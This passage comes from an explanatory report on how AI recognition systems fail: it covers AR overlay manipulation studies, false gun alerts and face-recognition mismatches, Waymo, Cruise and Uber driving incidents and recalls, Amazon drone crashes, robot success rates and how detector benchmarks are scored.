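The more important limit is that the definition requires virtual content to contradict other virtual content. A false arrow shown alone does not meet it, so an attacker who displays only consistent false content could avoid this kind of detection. The researchers also used a single app to draw both the genuine and the hostile content, so the videos test detection but not whether a hostile app could display such content on a real headset.

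The operating system can identify which app drew each element, and showing this to the wearer could provide some protection. Xiu and Gorlatova describe an earlier system, Arya, that changes virtual content when it would cover an important real object. Arya can protect only the kinds of object on its list, and it has to recognise them first.

### Whether wearers notice

People can identify many of these manipulations when they know what to look for. For AR-VIM, 26 participants rated whether videos contained an attack, and their agreement with the correct labels averaged 4.53 out of 5. Ten participants did the same for contradictions in ContrAR and averaged 4.66.

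These ratings are weak evidence about what happens in use. The AR-VIM participants had received an explanation of the attacks and saw each scene with and without the overlay, a comparison that a wearer cannot make. The ContrAR participants watched recordings and answered a direct question about contradictions. Neither group was doing another task at the same time, such as finding a room. *Demonstrating Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) describes a Quest 3 demonstration in a miniature city, built to let people experience such attacks, but it also leaves a proper user study for later.

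A better test keeps participants unaware of the attacks. In *Is It Real?* (2026), 26 people wearing an Apple Vision Pro believed they were evaluating apps that help with everyday tasks. Each person completed four tasks, and each app carried out a hidden attack while giving genuine guidance. One attack placed virtual obstacles along the walking route between stations. Participants were told about the deception only at the end. This is much closer to real use, although the participants were all between 20 and 38 and had only about ten minutes to get used to the headset. Regular wearers might be better at recognising virtual objects, or might trust them more.

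## False alarms and false matches from fixed cameras

Fixed cameras film people who, unlike the wearers of smart glasses, did not choose to use the device, and these people suffer most from its mistakes. The software behind the cameras mainly detects kinds of objects, such as guns, with detectors like those in cars, and matches faces against a list of known people. In both cases an alert usually goes to a person, who decides whether to approach someone or call the police. An innocent person can therefore be handcuffed because the software was wrong, because a reviewer agreed with it, or because a correction never reached the officers.

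### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a camera outside a railway station compares every face with a police watchlist. In a week 100,000 people pass, and ten of them are on the list. The system finds 90% of the listed people and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. That makes 9 correct alerts and 100 false ones, so only 9 of 109 alerts, or about 8%, are right. In general, if *r* is the share of passers-by who are listed, *h* the share of those whom the system finds, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags, then

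share of alerts that are right = *rh* / (*rh* + (1 − *r*)*f*)

The system's precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. An officer who acts on every alert will stop the wrong person eleven times out of twelve, even though the system gives the right result for 99.9% of the people who pass.

A higher threshold helps, at a price. These invented figures show the same 100,000 people at three settings:

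| Wrongly flagged | Listed people found | Correct alerts | False alerts | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 80% | 8 | 10 | 44% |
| 0.001% | 60% | 6 | 1 | 86% |

Guns in schools are much rarer than wanted people at a station. If a school district has 7,000 cameras and each raises only one false alarm every three years, the district gets about six false alarms a day, and on nearly every day it gets no real ones.

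### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools, in Maryland, introduced a system called Gun Detect in 2023 and had connected it to more than 7,000 existing cameras by the following spring. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) describes how it works. The software looks for objects that resemble firearms and estimates how likely each one is to be a gun. If the estimate passes a threshold, staff at the vendor, Omnilert, review the alert and can forward it to the district, which decides whether to involve the police.

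On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School with friends after football practice, eating crisps, when the software flagged him as having a gun, with a probability of 90% according to a later lawsuit. Investigators for Maryland's Inspector General for Education attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held an item that stuck out slightly beyond the fingers, the Baltimore Banner reports. Most headlines say instead that the software mistook the packet for a gun. If the investigators are right, the software may have learned a cue that often accompanies a gun, much as grass often accompanies a cow.

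Omnilert's reviewers then made the same mistake. A spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that they verified the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held", and that most people would still think so. Police showed the image to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has declined to share it, citing its privacy policy, so outsiders cannot judge the resemblance.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17, however, the principal reported the original alert to the school's resource officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours. The first officer arrived at 7:23. Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. The lawsuit alleges that they did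 the same to three of his friends.

By then, 17 minutes had passed since the recognition error was corrected. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The Inspector General found that zooming in on a phone could make someone overlook the separate text announcing a cancellation. Fifteen people had received the alert, and any of them could still act on it after it was cancelled, although the district says that it notifies principals only for their awareness.

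The district and Omnilert both said at first that the technology had worked as intended. That is defensible for software meant to pass possible threats to people, but it poorly describes a process that ended with guns pointed at a teenager. The district later retrained its administrators and accepted the Inspector General's recommendations, including a review of how many people receive alerts. Investigators could not confirm that staff had received the original training because nobody supplied attendance records. Four students sued on 17 November 2026, and Omnilert said it was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced", according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026).

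The Inspector General also reported that the system showed no bias, reasoning that it analyzes objects and does not take race into account. Allen's grandfather is unconvinced, and the reasoning is weak. Software can have a higher false-alarm rate for one group without receiving race as an input, as face recognition software often does. Settling the question would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

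### What the 99% figure means

According to the lawsuit, more than 99% of the district's alerts were false positives. The claim is based on findings, reported by Matthews, that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects the software first flagged and that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded over two years required police. At those rates, about 400 of every 10,000 initial flags would reach the district, and fewer than four would require police. But some of the alerts that didn't require police showed replica weapons or objects worth a closer look, and a detector arguably should flag a realistic toy gun.

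The number of false positives depends on how they are defined. Charles County, also in Maryland, uses the same product, and its security director told the *Banner* that it had produced no false positives. The director also described contacting parents when flagged children turned out to have toy weapons, so the county evidently does not count toys as errors. The director said that "principals are not security experts," and the county uses a simpler procedure in which alerts go only to the security team.

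None of these figures shows how many real guns the software misses. In January 2025, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante. GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025) reports that Omnilert's software did not detect the gun. An injured student sued in May 2026, alleging that the company had not adequately disclosed limits on camera placement, lighting, distance and visibility. No court has ruled on the allegation. Lowering the detection threshold might help the software detect a gun that is hard to see on camera, but it would also produce more false alerts and would not help detect a gun inside a bag.

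### How software matches a face

After finding a face, face recognition software must also decide whose it is. *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual sequence (Grother, 2026). The software finds and aligns the face, then a neural network converts it to a list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to produce similar templates for photographs of the same person and dissimilar ones for different people. The software compares two templates to get a similarity score, and the system's owner chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a match.

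Face recognition algorithms do not score similarity on a common scale. For two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, one company's algorithm gave a score of 6,804 and another's gave 0.41, and both scores indicated a strong match. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that such scores are not probabilities, so a score of 90 does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person.

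A phone or a passport gate checks a claimed identity, which takes one comparison. A watchlist camera searches a list, and every entry is another chance for a false match. If *q* is the probability that two different people match, and the comparisons are independent, then for a list of *N* people

probability of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ

Apple claims a *q* of about one in a million for Face ID. At that rate, a list of 1,000 people gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the same as at the railway station. A list of 10,000 gives 1%, and with 12 million people a false match is almost certain. The formula is only a guide, because some algorithms do not search by making a series of separate comparisons.

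### Good photographs, bad photographs and unequal errors

The best face recognition algorithms are now very accurate on good photographs. In a 2024 NIST list-search test, NEC's algorithm missed 0.15% of people, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people, and current algorithms could rank it first even when the search photograph showed him in full profile.

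Face recognition algorithms are less reliable when a long time separates the two pictures, particularly if the person was young in the first. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 15.5% of women and 22.3% of men ten years after they were enrolled in their early teens.

Poor images cause misses, but they can also cause false matches. Grother shows two different people getting a high similarity score when one of the images is only 32 by 24 pixels. Fixed cameras easily produce faces that small. A camera with 1,920 pixels across a 90-degree view records a scene 20 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres, so a face 15 centimetres wide covers about 14 pixels. A system should reject such a face before attempting a comparison.

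Better cameras do not eliminate differences in error rates between demographic groups. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that misses depend strongly on image quality, for example when a camera underexposes dark skin, but false matches occur even in pristine photographs, mainly because some faces are alike. An algorithm may also be worse at telling people apart if their demographic group was rare in its training data.

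False-match rates can differ widely between demographic groups. One of Grother's examples sets the threshold for an overall false-alarm rate of 0.2%. For East Asian women who were not on the list, about 1 search in 16 returned another East Asian woman. The comparable rate for East European men was about 1 in 1,300, some 80 times lower. Part of the difference comes from NIST's list, which has 94,115 East Asian women and 17,188 East European men. Searches for East Asian women therefore have 5.5 times as many chances for a false match, which would leave a roughly fifteenfold difference due to the algorithm itself.

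Face recognition algorithms differ greatly in how much their false positive rates vary between demographic groups. In 2019, NIST found higher rates of false positives for Black women in searches of US mugshots, but the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*). A buyer can therefore avoid much of the problem by choosing one of the more equitable algorithms.

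British tests of police systems also show how much the threshold matters. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested the live system used by London's Metropolitan Police with a watchlist of 10,000. At one threshold, the system found 89% of listed people and wrongly flagged about 1 passer-by in 6,000. At the railway station, those rates would produce 9 correct alerts and 17 false ones. At a slightly higher threshold, the system produced no false alerts in the test.

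In December 2025, the Home Office published more troubling results from the laboratory's test of the search tool in the UK's Police National Database. At a low threshold, the false-alarm rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people, 5.5% for Black people overall and 9.9% for Black women.

### From a candidate to an arrest

Police often use face recognition after a crime to search a database with a picture of an unknown suspect. Many systems used this way apply no threshold and return a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, however low the scores. If the suspect is not in the database, every candidate is wrong, and only the human reviewer can prevent a false match. In Grother's terms, the algorithm's false-alarm rate for such searches is 100%.

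People are not very good at comparing photographs of strangers. Grother judges that algorithms are far better at it, especially when the human reviewer is tired, untrained or hurried. Reviewing search results is also harder than an ordinary comparison, because the candidates are the most similar faces among millions. If 400 of 1,000 searches are for people who are not in the database, and reviewers wrongly choose someone in a tenth of those 400, police get 40 false leads.

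A threshold helps only if investigators keep to it. In Grother's illustration of Clearview AI's system, a search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing, but the investigator can lower the threshold to 42 and get two leads.

In two American cases, police arrested a man after a false face recognition match. In Detroit, a search using a dim still from a shop's security video returned Robert Williams's driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen only the video then picked him out of a set of photographs. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 over watches stolen from the shop, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks in 2019 after a search using the photograph on a suspect's fake driving licence matched him. Parks spent ten days in jail, *The New York Times* reported.

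In both cases the algorithm's first error was to return an innocent lookalike, which is normal for a search that always returns someone. The more serious failure came when police treated a lead as an identification. In Williams's case, the photo line-up seemed to confirm the match but added little, because the software had chosen him for resembling the man in the video and the witness was comparing him with the same video. Evidence of where he was at the time, or what he owned, would have been an independent check. Algorithms have improved a lot since these arrests, which should mean fewer bad candidates, but a better algorithm cannot find a suspect who is not in the database.

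Shops have made similar mistakes with live cameras. The US Federal Trade Commission found that a system at the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had produced thousands of false matches, and in 2023 it banned the company from using such technology for five years.

### What these systems have caught

The strongest evidence in favour of live face recognition comes from London, where the Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from its use in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and raised 2,077 alerts, of which the force counted 10 as false. By that count, more than 99% of alerts were right, compared with 8% in the railway station example. A strict threshold and a carefully chosen location can therefore make most alerts correct even when the base rate is low. Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, a worrying proportion, although ten cases are too few to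 support a firm conclusion. The figures leave out listed people whom the cameras missed, and they do not show how many of the arrests police would have made anyway.

The case for gun detection relies more on what it might prevent. Omnilert argues that ordinary cameras are useful only after a tragedy, whereas its software can detect a visible gun in less than a second, ABC17 News reports. Monitoring is also cheap, at about $5 per student a year in Baltimore County. A county councilman said that officials had shown him examples in which the system "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the public statement describes none of them. A false alert does little harm if trained staff dismiss it in two minutes, and even thousands may be worth accepting to stop one shooting. This argument fails if false alerts get past those staff, as happened at Kenwood.

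### Face matching through glasses

The same matching is now being used with wearable cameras. In 2024, two Harvard students showed that they could identify strangers by sending video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to a public face-search website. In February 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Meta planned to add face recognition, internally called Name Tag, to its glasses.

Glasses capture faces that are turned away, badly lit or blurred by the wearer's movement, and nobody asks the subject to face the camera and stand still. Searching a longer list also produces more false matches. With a false-match rate of one in a million, searching 500 of the wearer's contacts gives a false match for about 1 stranger in 2,000. Searching a billion photographs from the web would give around a thousand false matches for each face, unless the threshold were far stricter. There is no trained reviewer, so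 only the wearer can question the name on the display, and they probably asked because they did not recognise the face.

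## Recognition failures in driverless cars, drones and robots

A person can still question a wrong answer from a fixed camera or a pair of smart glasses, but a driverless car acts on its software's answer, often within a fraction of a second. Between recognising an object and moving the wheels, the car makes a long series of further calculations, where many errors happen. Official documents sometimes identify the step that went wrong and sometimes describe only what the vehicle did.

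### From a detection to a movement

After detection, tracking software gives each object a position and a velocity. With each new frame, it corrects its prediction of where the object should be:

predicted position = old position + velocity × time

new estimate = predicted position + *K* × (measured position − predicted position)

*K* lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller when the measurement is less reliable. Suppose a pedestrian is 5 metres from the car's lane and walking towards it at 1.4 m/s. A tenth of a second later, the predicted distance is 4.86 metres. If the detector measures 4.66 metres and *K* is 0.3, the new estimate is 4.80 metres. The software corrects the velocity in a similar way.

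The software then predicts where each object will go over the next few seconds. A straight-line prediction works for about a second, but people stop, turn and react to the car, so the software usually calculates several possible paths and gives each a probability. It might give a pedestrian at the kerb an 80% chance of waiting and a 20% chance of stepping out. It also predicts intentions, such as whether a bus is about to pull away.

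A stored map supplies lanes, speed limits and permanent signs, so the car does not have to recognise them all at speed. But a road crew can close a lane overnight, and the software must then decide whether to follow the map or the cones.

Finally, a planner compares possible movements. In a simple version, it gives each one a score and chooses the lowest:

expected cost of a plan = Σ (probability of each future × cost of the plan in that future)

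The planning software penalizes possible plans for collisions, broken traffic rules, hard braking and delay. A controller turns the chosen plan into steering, braking and acceleration, and keeps correcting these as the car moves.

A driverless car that enters a closed lane may have missed the cones, detected them without identifying the closure, or identified the closure but given it less weight than avoiding a slow lorry. Better cameras would help only if the car missed the cones.

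### Two crashes with different causes

In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in its 2019 report that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her earlier movement each time the category changed.

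That record matters because a single position does not show how fast or in which direction someone is moving. Someone 4 metres from the lane and walking towards it at 1.5 m/s will reach it in 2.7 seconds, but software with no record of their movement may predict that they will stay where they are. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time. When Uber's software calculated that a collision was imminent, it held back hard braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless stops. The NTSB found that the immediate cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road.

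In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall filing, its collision software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is a reasonable response to a minor bump, but here the car should have stayed still.

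### Five recalls at Waymo

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, operates several thousand driverless taxis in US cities. A US recall is a formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. Waymo owns the affected cars and can change their software remotely, so they do not have to go to a garage. Five of its recent recalls concern the way its cars respond to things on the road:

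| Subject and date of recall | Vehicles or systems | What the cars did | Step at fault, according to Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped or slowed, then drove on | Prediction and priorities |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Detected water, slowed and continued | Choice of action |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered closed roads and lanes | Recognition, priorities or both |
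| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed lanes and continued | Not stated |
| Manual traffic control, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police signals | Not fully stated |

Waymo explicitly mentions failed recognition only for the construction zones, and even there it may not be the whole cause.

Press accounts differ on the size of the November recalls. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488 and says each recall appears to cover the entire driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871, but that number matches the June recall filing and was probably copied from it.

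### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and along its other side. Nobody was in the car to supervise it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and NHTSA judged it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

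Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public and school buses. The fault began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed it broadly in mid-September. While a car was yielding to a school bus, the software could then determine that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move it out of the way.

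A change in prediction can alter what the car does even if the detector works as before. Suppose, as an invented example, that waiting carries a penalty of 10 if the car is blocking the bus and none if it is not. Driving on carries a penalty of 50 if the car is not blocking the bus and none if it is.

| Estimated chance that the car is blocking the bus | Expected cost of waiting | Expected cost of driving on | Choice |
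|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7 | 15 | Wait |
| 90% | 9 | 5 | Drive on |

The new estimate of 90% is wrong, but the scoring is also badly designed, because passing the bus is illegal and dangerous even if the car is blocking it. To remedy this, Waymo changed the priorities so that getting out of the way no longer outranks staying still for a school bus. Testing whether the detector can find flashing lights and stop arms would have revealed neither problem.

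Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. Its engineers identified the cause in October while studying a rise in such incidents, and the company updated all the cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Before deciding on a recall in December, its safety board reviewed information that included how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

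The incidents continued. Lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that it had recorded 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one, according to The Robot Report, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. Five of the 19 came after Waymo had assured the district that its software updates would solve the problem. It is unclear whether these five show that the updates failed, because Waymo was still rolling out the update for part of November and some of the cars may not have had it yet. On 24 November, Topka emailed Waymo on NHTSA's behalf to ask whether the company had stopped driving at pick-up and drop-off times, as the district had requested (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025).

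On 6 November 2026, the regulator opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the remedy was adequate and what had caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's opening document, in which "a majority" of the incidents it had identified came after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents it identified is confidential.

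The fix could have made incidents less frequent even if most of them happened after it. If there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 30 in the ten months after, 60% came after it, but the rate fell from ten a month to three. The number of cars and the miles they drove near schools would also affect the comparison. Without the confidential totals, outsiders cannot tell whether incidents became less common.

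NHTSA has not established why the later incidents happened. The original fault may have persisted in some situations, or the cars may have missed a stop arm partly hidden by a tree or lorry. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the original defect led cars to slow or stop and then pass the bus. If cars in the later incidents never slowed, that would suggest a different fault, possibly in recognition.

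Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but many schools close for the summer, so the cars had few chances to fail in several of those months. Citations also depend on someone recording the incident and reporting it to the police. The NTSB began its own investigation of the school-bus incidents in January, according to School Bus Fleet's *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation* (2026).

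In a separate case the same month, a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) records the opening of an investigation, which is not a finding that the car failed to recognise the child. Knowing where the collision happened does little to explain its cause. The car could have detected the child late because something blocked its view, or detected the child early and braked too gently.

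### Driving between the cones

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo stated that the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs and drove past them. This is the clearest recognition failure in the five recalls, though Waymo does not say whether the cars failed to detect the signs or detected but misinterpreted them. Road authorities had planned the closures in advance, so better map information could have kept the cars away even if they had missed every sign.

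Waymo restricted freeway driving, made changes and lifted the restrictions. Then, on 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes closed for construction. Waymo attributed this to giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone", so the seven entries could be planning errors, recognition errors or a mixture.

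Both explanations are plausible. If cones stand 30 metres apart, each gap is several times the length of a car. Even if the detector finds every cone, the planner may treat the gaps as open road unless other software joins the cones into a continuous barrier. The planner may also favour a closed lane because it often contains less traffic than any other lane. If the planner gives too little weight to the closure, it may rate moving around the cones as the safer way to avoid a braking lorry.

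Waymo addressed both possibilities with new software that recognises freeway construction zones better, gives them more weight compared with other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Slowing down is sensible because it does not require certain recognition of a zone, and halving a car's speed from 30 to 15 m/s cuts its braking distance from 64 metres to 16. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and the help that remote staff can give a car that has entered one. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and all its driverless cars had the update by 29 June.

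By autumn, the cars were entering closed lanes again. According to Rivers, the recall documents list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The department also cited a car that had tried to pass a police vehicle during a traffic break, in which an officer slows all the lanes behind. Rivers reports that this car drove briefly onto the shoulder.

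A driverless car can label the objects in a traffic break correctly and still misinterpret the scene. Its detector may identify the police car, and its tracker may measure the police car's speed exactly, but neither result alone shows that nobody may overtake it. The department's published account does not make clear whether Waymo's software recognised the traffic break.

According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Waymo suspended freeway trips nationwide in the week after the ban, which left the fleet mainly on local roads and minor state highways. It filed the new recall the following day. Waymo said that in "unusual circumstances" a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, but did not explain in that description whether the cars recognised the closures. The company reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy.

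The June remedy evidently did not prevent every entry. It may have made entries less frequent, but this is impossible to tell because nobody has published how many closed lanes the cars passed safely. Still, 11 incidents in the six weeks after an update meant to address almost the same problem suggest that Waymo had not found all the causes or that its tests did not represent real roadworks well enough. Roadworks vary widely, and some difficult layouts may be rare in both training data and tests.

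### An officer hidden from view

The second November recall concerns junctions where police or other emergency staff direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision that Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes briefly. A Waymo car followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo completed an update on 6 November, two weeks before announcing the recall.

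The car had evidently recognised the officer's directions at first. After the officer disappeared from view, its software may have dropped the officer's track, kept the track but let the instruction expire, or failed to recognise a new signal.

Any such system needs a rule for how long an instruction lasts. If a lorry 18 metres long passes at 5 m/s, it hides the officer for at least 3.6 seconds. A car that stores "stop" for only two seconds will start moving while the officer still has a hand up, but one that stores it for a minute may block the junction after the officer has left. The sign-recognition systems described earlier have an easier task, because a speed limit sign stays in one place and does not change.

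### Water and smoke

The flood recall is the clearest case of a car detecting a hazard correctly and then responding badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. A more accurate water detector would not have helped unless it changed the car's decision to continue.

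A camera records the surface of the water and not its depth, so 10 centimetres of muddy water can look the same as 60, and the planner has to act on an uncertain estimate. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, but in deep water a slower car can still lose control. The car had no way to measure the depth, and with no passenger aboard, stopping would have had little downside.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain, the set of places, weather, speeds and other conditions in which an automated system is designed to work. It used weather controls and map changes to keep the cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. This is a sound precaution, but it did not make the cars any better at dealing with floods. It also relies partly on weather forecasts, which don't cover floods from other causes, such as a burst water main.

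Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, issued a recall over smoke in July 2026. Smoke obscures the camera's view and can reflect some of a lidar's pulses. If the software treats those echoes as a solid object, the car may stop unnecessarily. If it filters them out, it may also discard a weak echo from a person behind the smoke. A car that recognises smoke correctly must still decide whether to stop, turn round or continue, and stopping in front of a fire engine is dangerous. Knowing only that the recall concerned smoke, we can't tell which of these steps was at fault. As in NHTSA's investigation of Tesla, detecting poor visibility matters as much as detecting what is ahead.

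### Delivery drones that cut their motors in mid-air

When recognition is uncertain, a car can often reduce the danger by stopping. But a drone falls if its propellers stop, so even a false reading from a simple sensor can destroy it.

Two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in December 2024 during tests in light rain at Pendleton, Oregon. Bloomberg reported in May 2025, from NTSB records, that false lidar readings had led the software to conclude that the drones had landed. It then shut off the motors, as it should after a landing, but the drones were still around 200 feet up. A recent software change had made the lidar readings more vulnerable to rain. Both crashes came from an error in judging height rather than in identifying an object.

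An earlier Amazon model had contact switches on its legs to detect landing, but the MK30 did not. Suppose the lidar falsely reports a landing once in 10,000 flights, and a switch is falsely closed at the same moment once in 1,000. If the errors are independent, requiring both signals reduces false landings to one in 10 million flights. Rain that disrupts the lidar would not close a switch, so independence is more plausible here than for two cameras in the same fog. Amazon objected to the suggestion that the switches would have prevented the crashes. Amazon is right that changing one part of an aircraft can have other effects, but a second kind of landing signal would have directly checked the reading that failed.

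Obstacles such as cranes and cables cause a different problem. In October 2025, two MK30 drones hit a construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, and in November another clipped an internet cable in Waco, Texas. Cranes move and may be missing from a stored map, while cables are hard to see because they are so thin. In the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a cable 1 centimetre thick and 20 metres away is half a pixel wide, and a drone flying at 15 m/s would reach it in 1.3 seconds. The collisions alone do not show whether the drones failed to detect the obstacles or detected them too late, so they are weaker evidence about recognition than the lidar findings from Pendleton.

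### Robots in a factory and in a simulator

Robots that handle objects fail more often than driverless cars, but most of their failures do far less harm. Developers often summarise a robot's performance as a success rate. For example, a humanoid robot that picks and packs car parts on a production line might succeed in 95% of its attempts.

Whether a 95% success rate is good enough for regular use depends on what counts as a success and what happens after a failure. If each attempt involves one part, someone must correct 50 failures in every 1,000 attempts. If a box needs ten parts and the errors are independent, the robot fills only about 60% of boxes without a mistake. A dropped part is usually a nuisance, but an unnoticed wrong part could stop the line later.

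A success rate for the whole task also combines recognition with gripping and movement. The robot may identify the correct part but drop it, or it may securely grip the wrong one. To separate these errors, a tester would have to record which part the robot selected as well as whether the part ended up in the right place. A production line is a controlled setting, with known parts and fairly steady lighting, so a success rate measured there does not show how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen or respond to a person reaching across its path.

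A simulator can cover a broader set of tasks. Suppose a general-purpose language model controls a simulated humanoid, tries ten tasks ten times each, and succeeds in 60 of the 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, its true success rate on this test is between roughly 50% and 69%, based on statistical uncertainty alone. The average may also hide large differences between tasks, because a model that always completes six tasks and always fails the other four would score the same as one that completes each task 60% of the time.

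The 95% and 60% figures in these invented examples would not be directly comparable, because packing car parts is a narrow job and the simulated tasks are more varied. Still, a robot that fails four times in ten is too unreliable to work near people without supervision.

Simulation makes repeated trials cheap and safe, and it lets every model start from the same position. But it leaves out much of what makes real robots unreliable, including worn joints, cables that snag and floors that are slippery in one corner. A simulator can also pause while a model computes its next step, whereas a real cup keeps falling. Simulated images may also be cleaner than real ones, and the GlassGround results suggest that a robot that reliably recognises a simulated cup may still miss a real one under a kitchen lamp.

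## What benchmark scores show and what they hide

Developers often choose the recognition model for a car, robot or headset by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test images with known answers and a scoring rule. Because every model is tested on the same images, comparisons are quick and cheap. But a device will process different images in use, and some of its errors will matter far more than the scoring rule reflects.

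### How a benchmark is built and scored

Benchmark builders collect images, pay people to label them and usually divide them into three sets. Developers fit a model's weights on the training set, use the validation set to choose settings such as how long to train, and measure the final score on the test set. Some builders keep the test labels secret and score entries on a server.

The usual score for a detector is average precision, the area under a curve of precision against recall. Suppose a test contains four pedestrians and a detector returns five boxes. Sorted by confidence, they give:

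| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.80 | No | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | Yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.40 | No | 60% | 75% |

Each correct box raises recall by a quarter, so it contributes a quarter of the precision at that point. The detector never found the fourth pedestrian, who contributes nothing:

average precision = ¼ × (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) = 0.69

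That result is for a minimum IoU of 0.5. At a minimum of 0.75, if the second box has an IoU of 0.6 and the other two correct boxes are above 0.75, average precision drops to ¼ × (1 + 0.5) = 0.38. COCO's mAP is the mean of average precision over ten IoU minimums and 80 categories.

Average precision uses only the order of the confidence scores. Halving every score in the table would leave the average precision at 0.69, but a device with a threshold of 0.5 would then discard all five boxes. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) found no correlation between average precision and how closely detectors' class probabilities matched human annotators' judgements.

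### Test images that are not new

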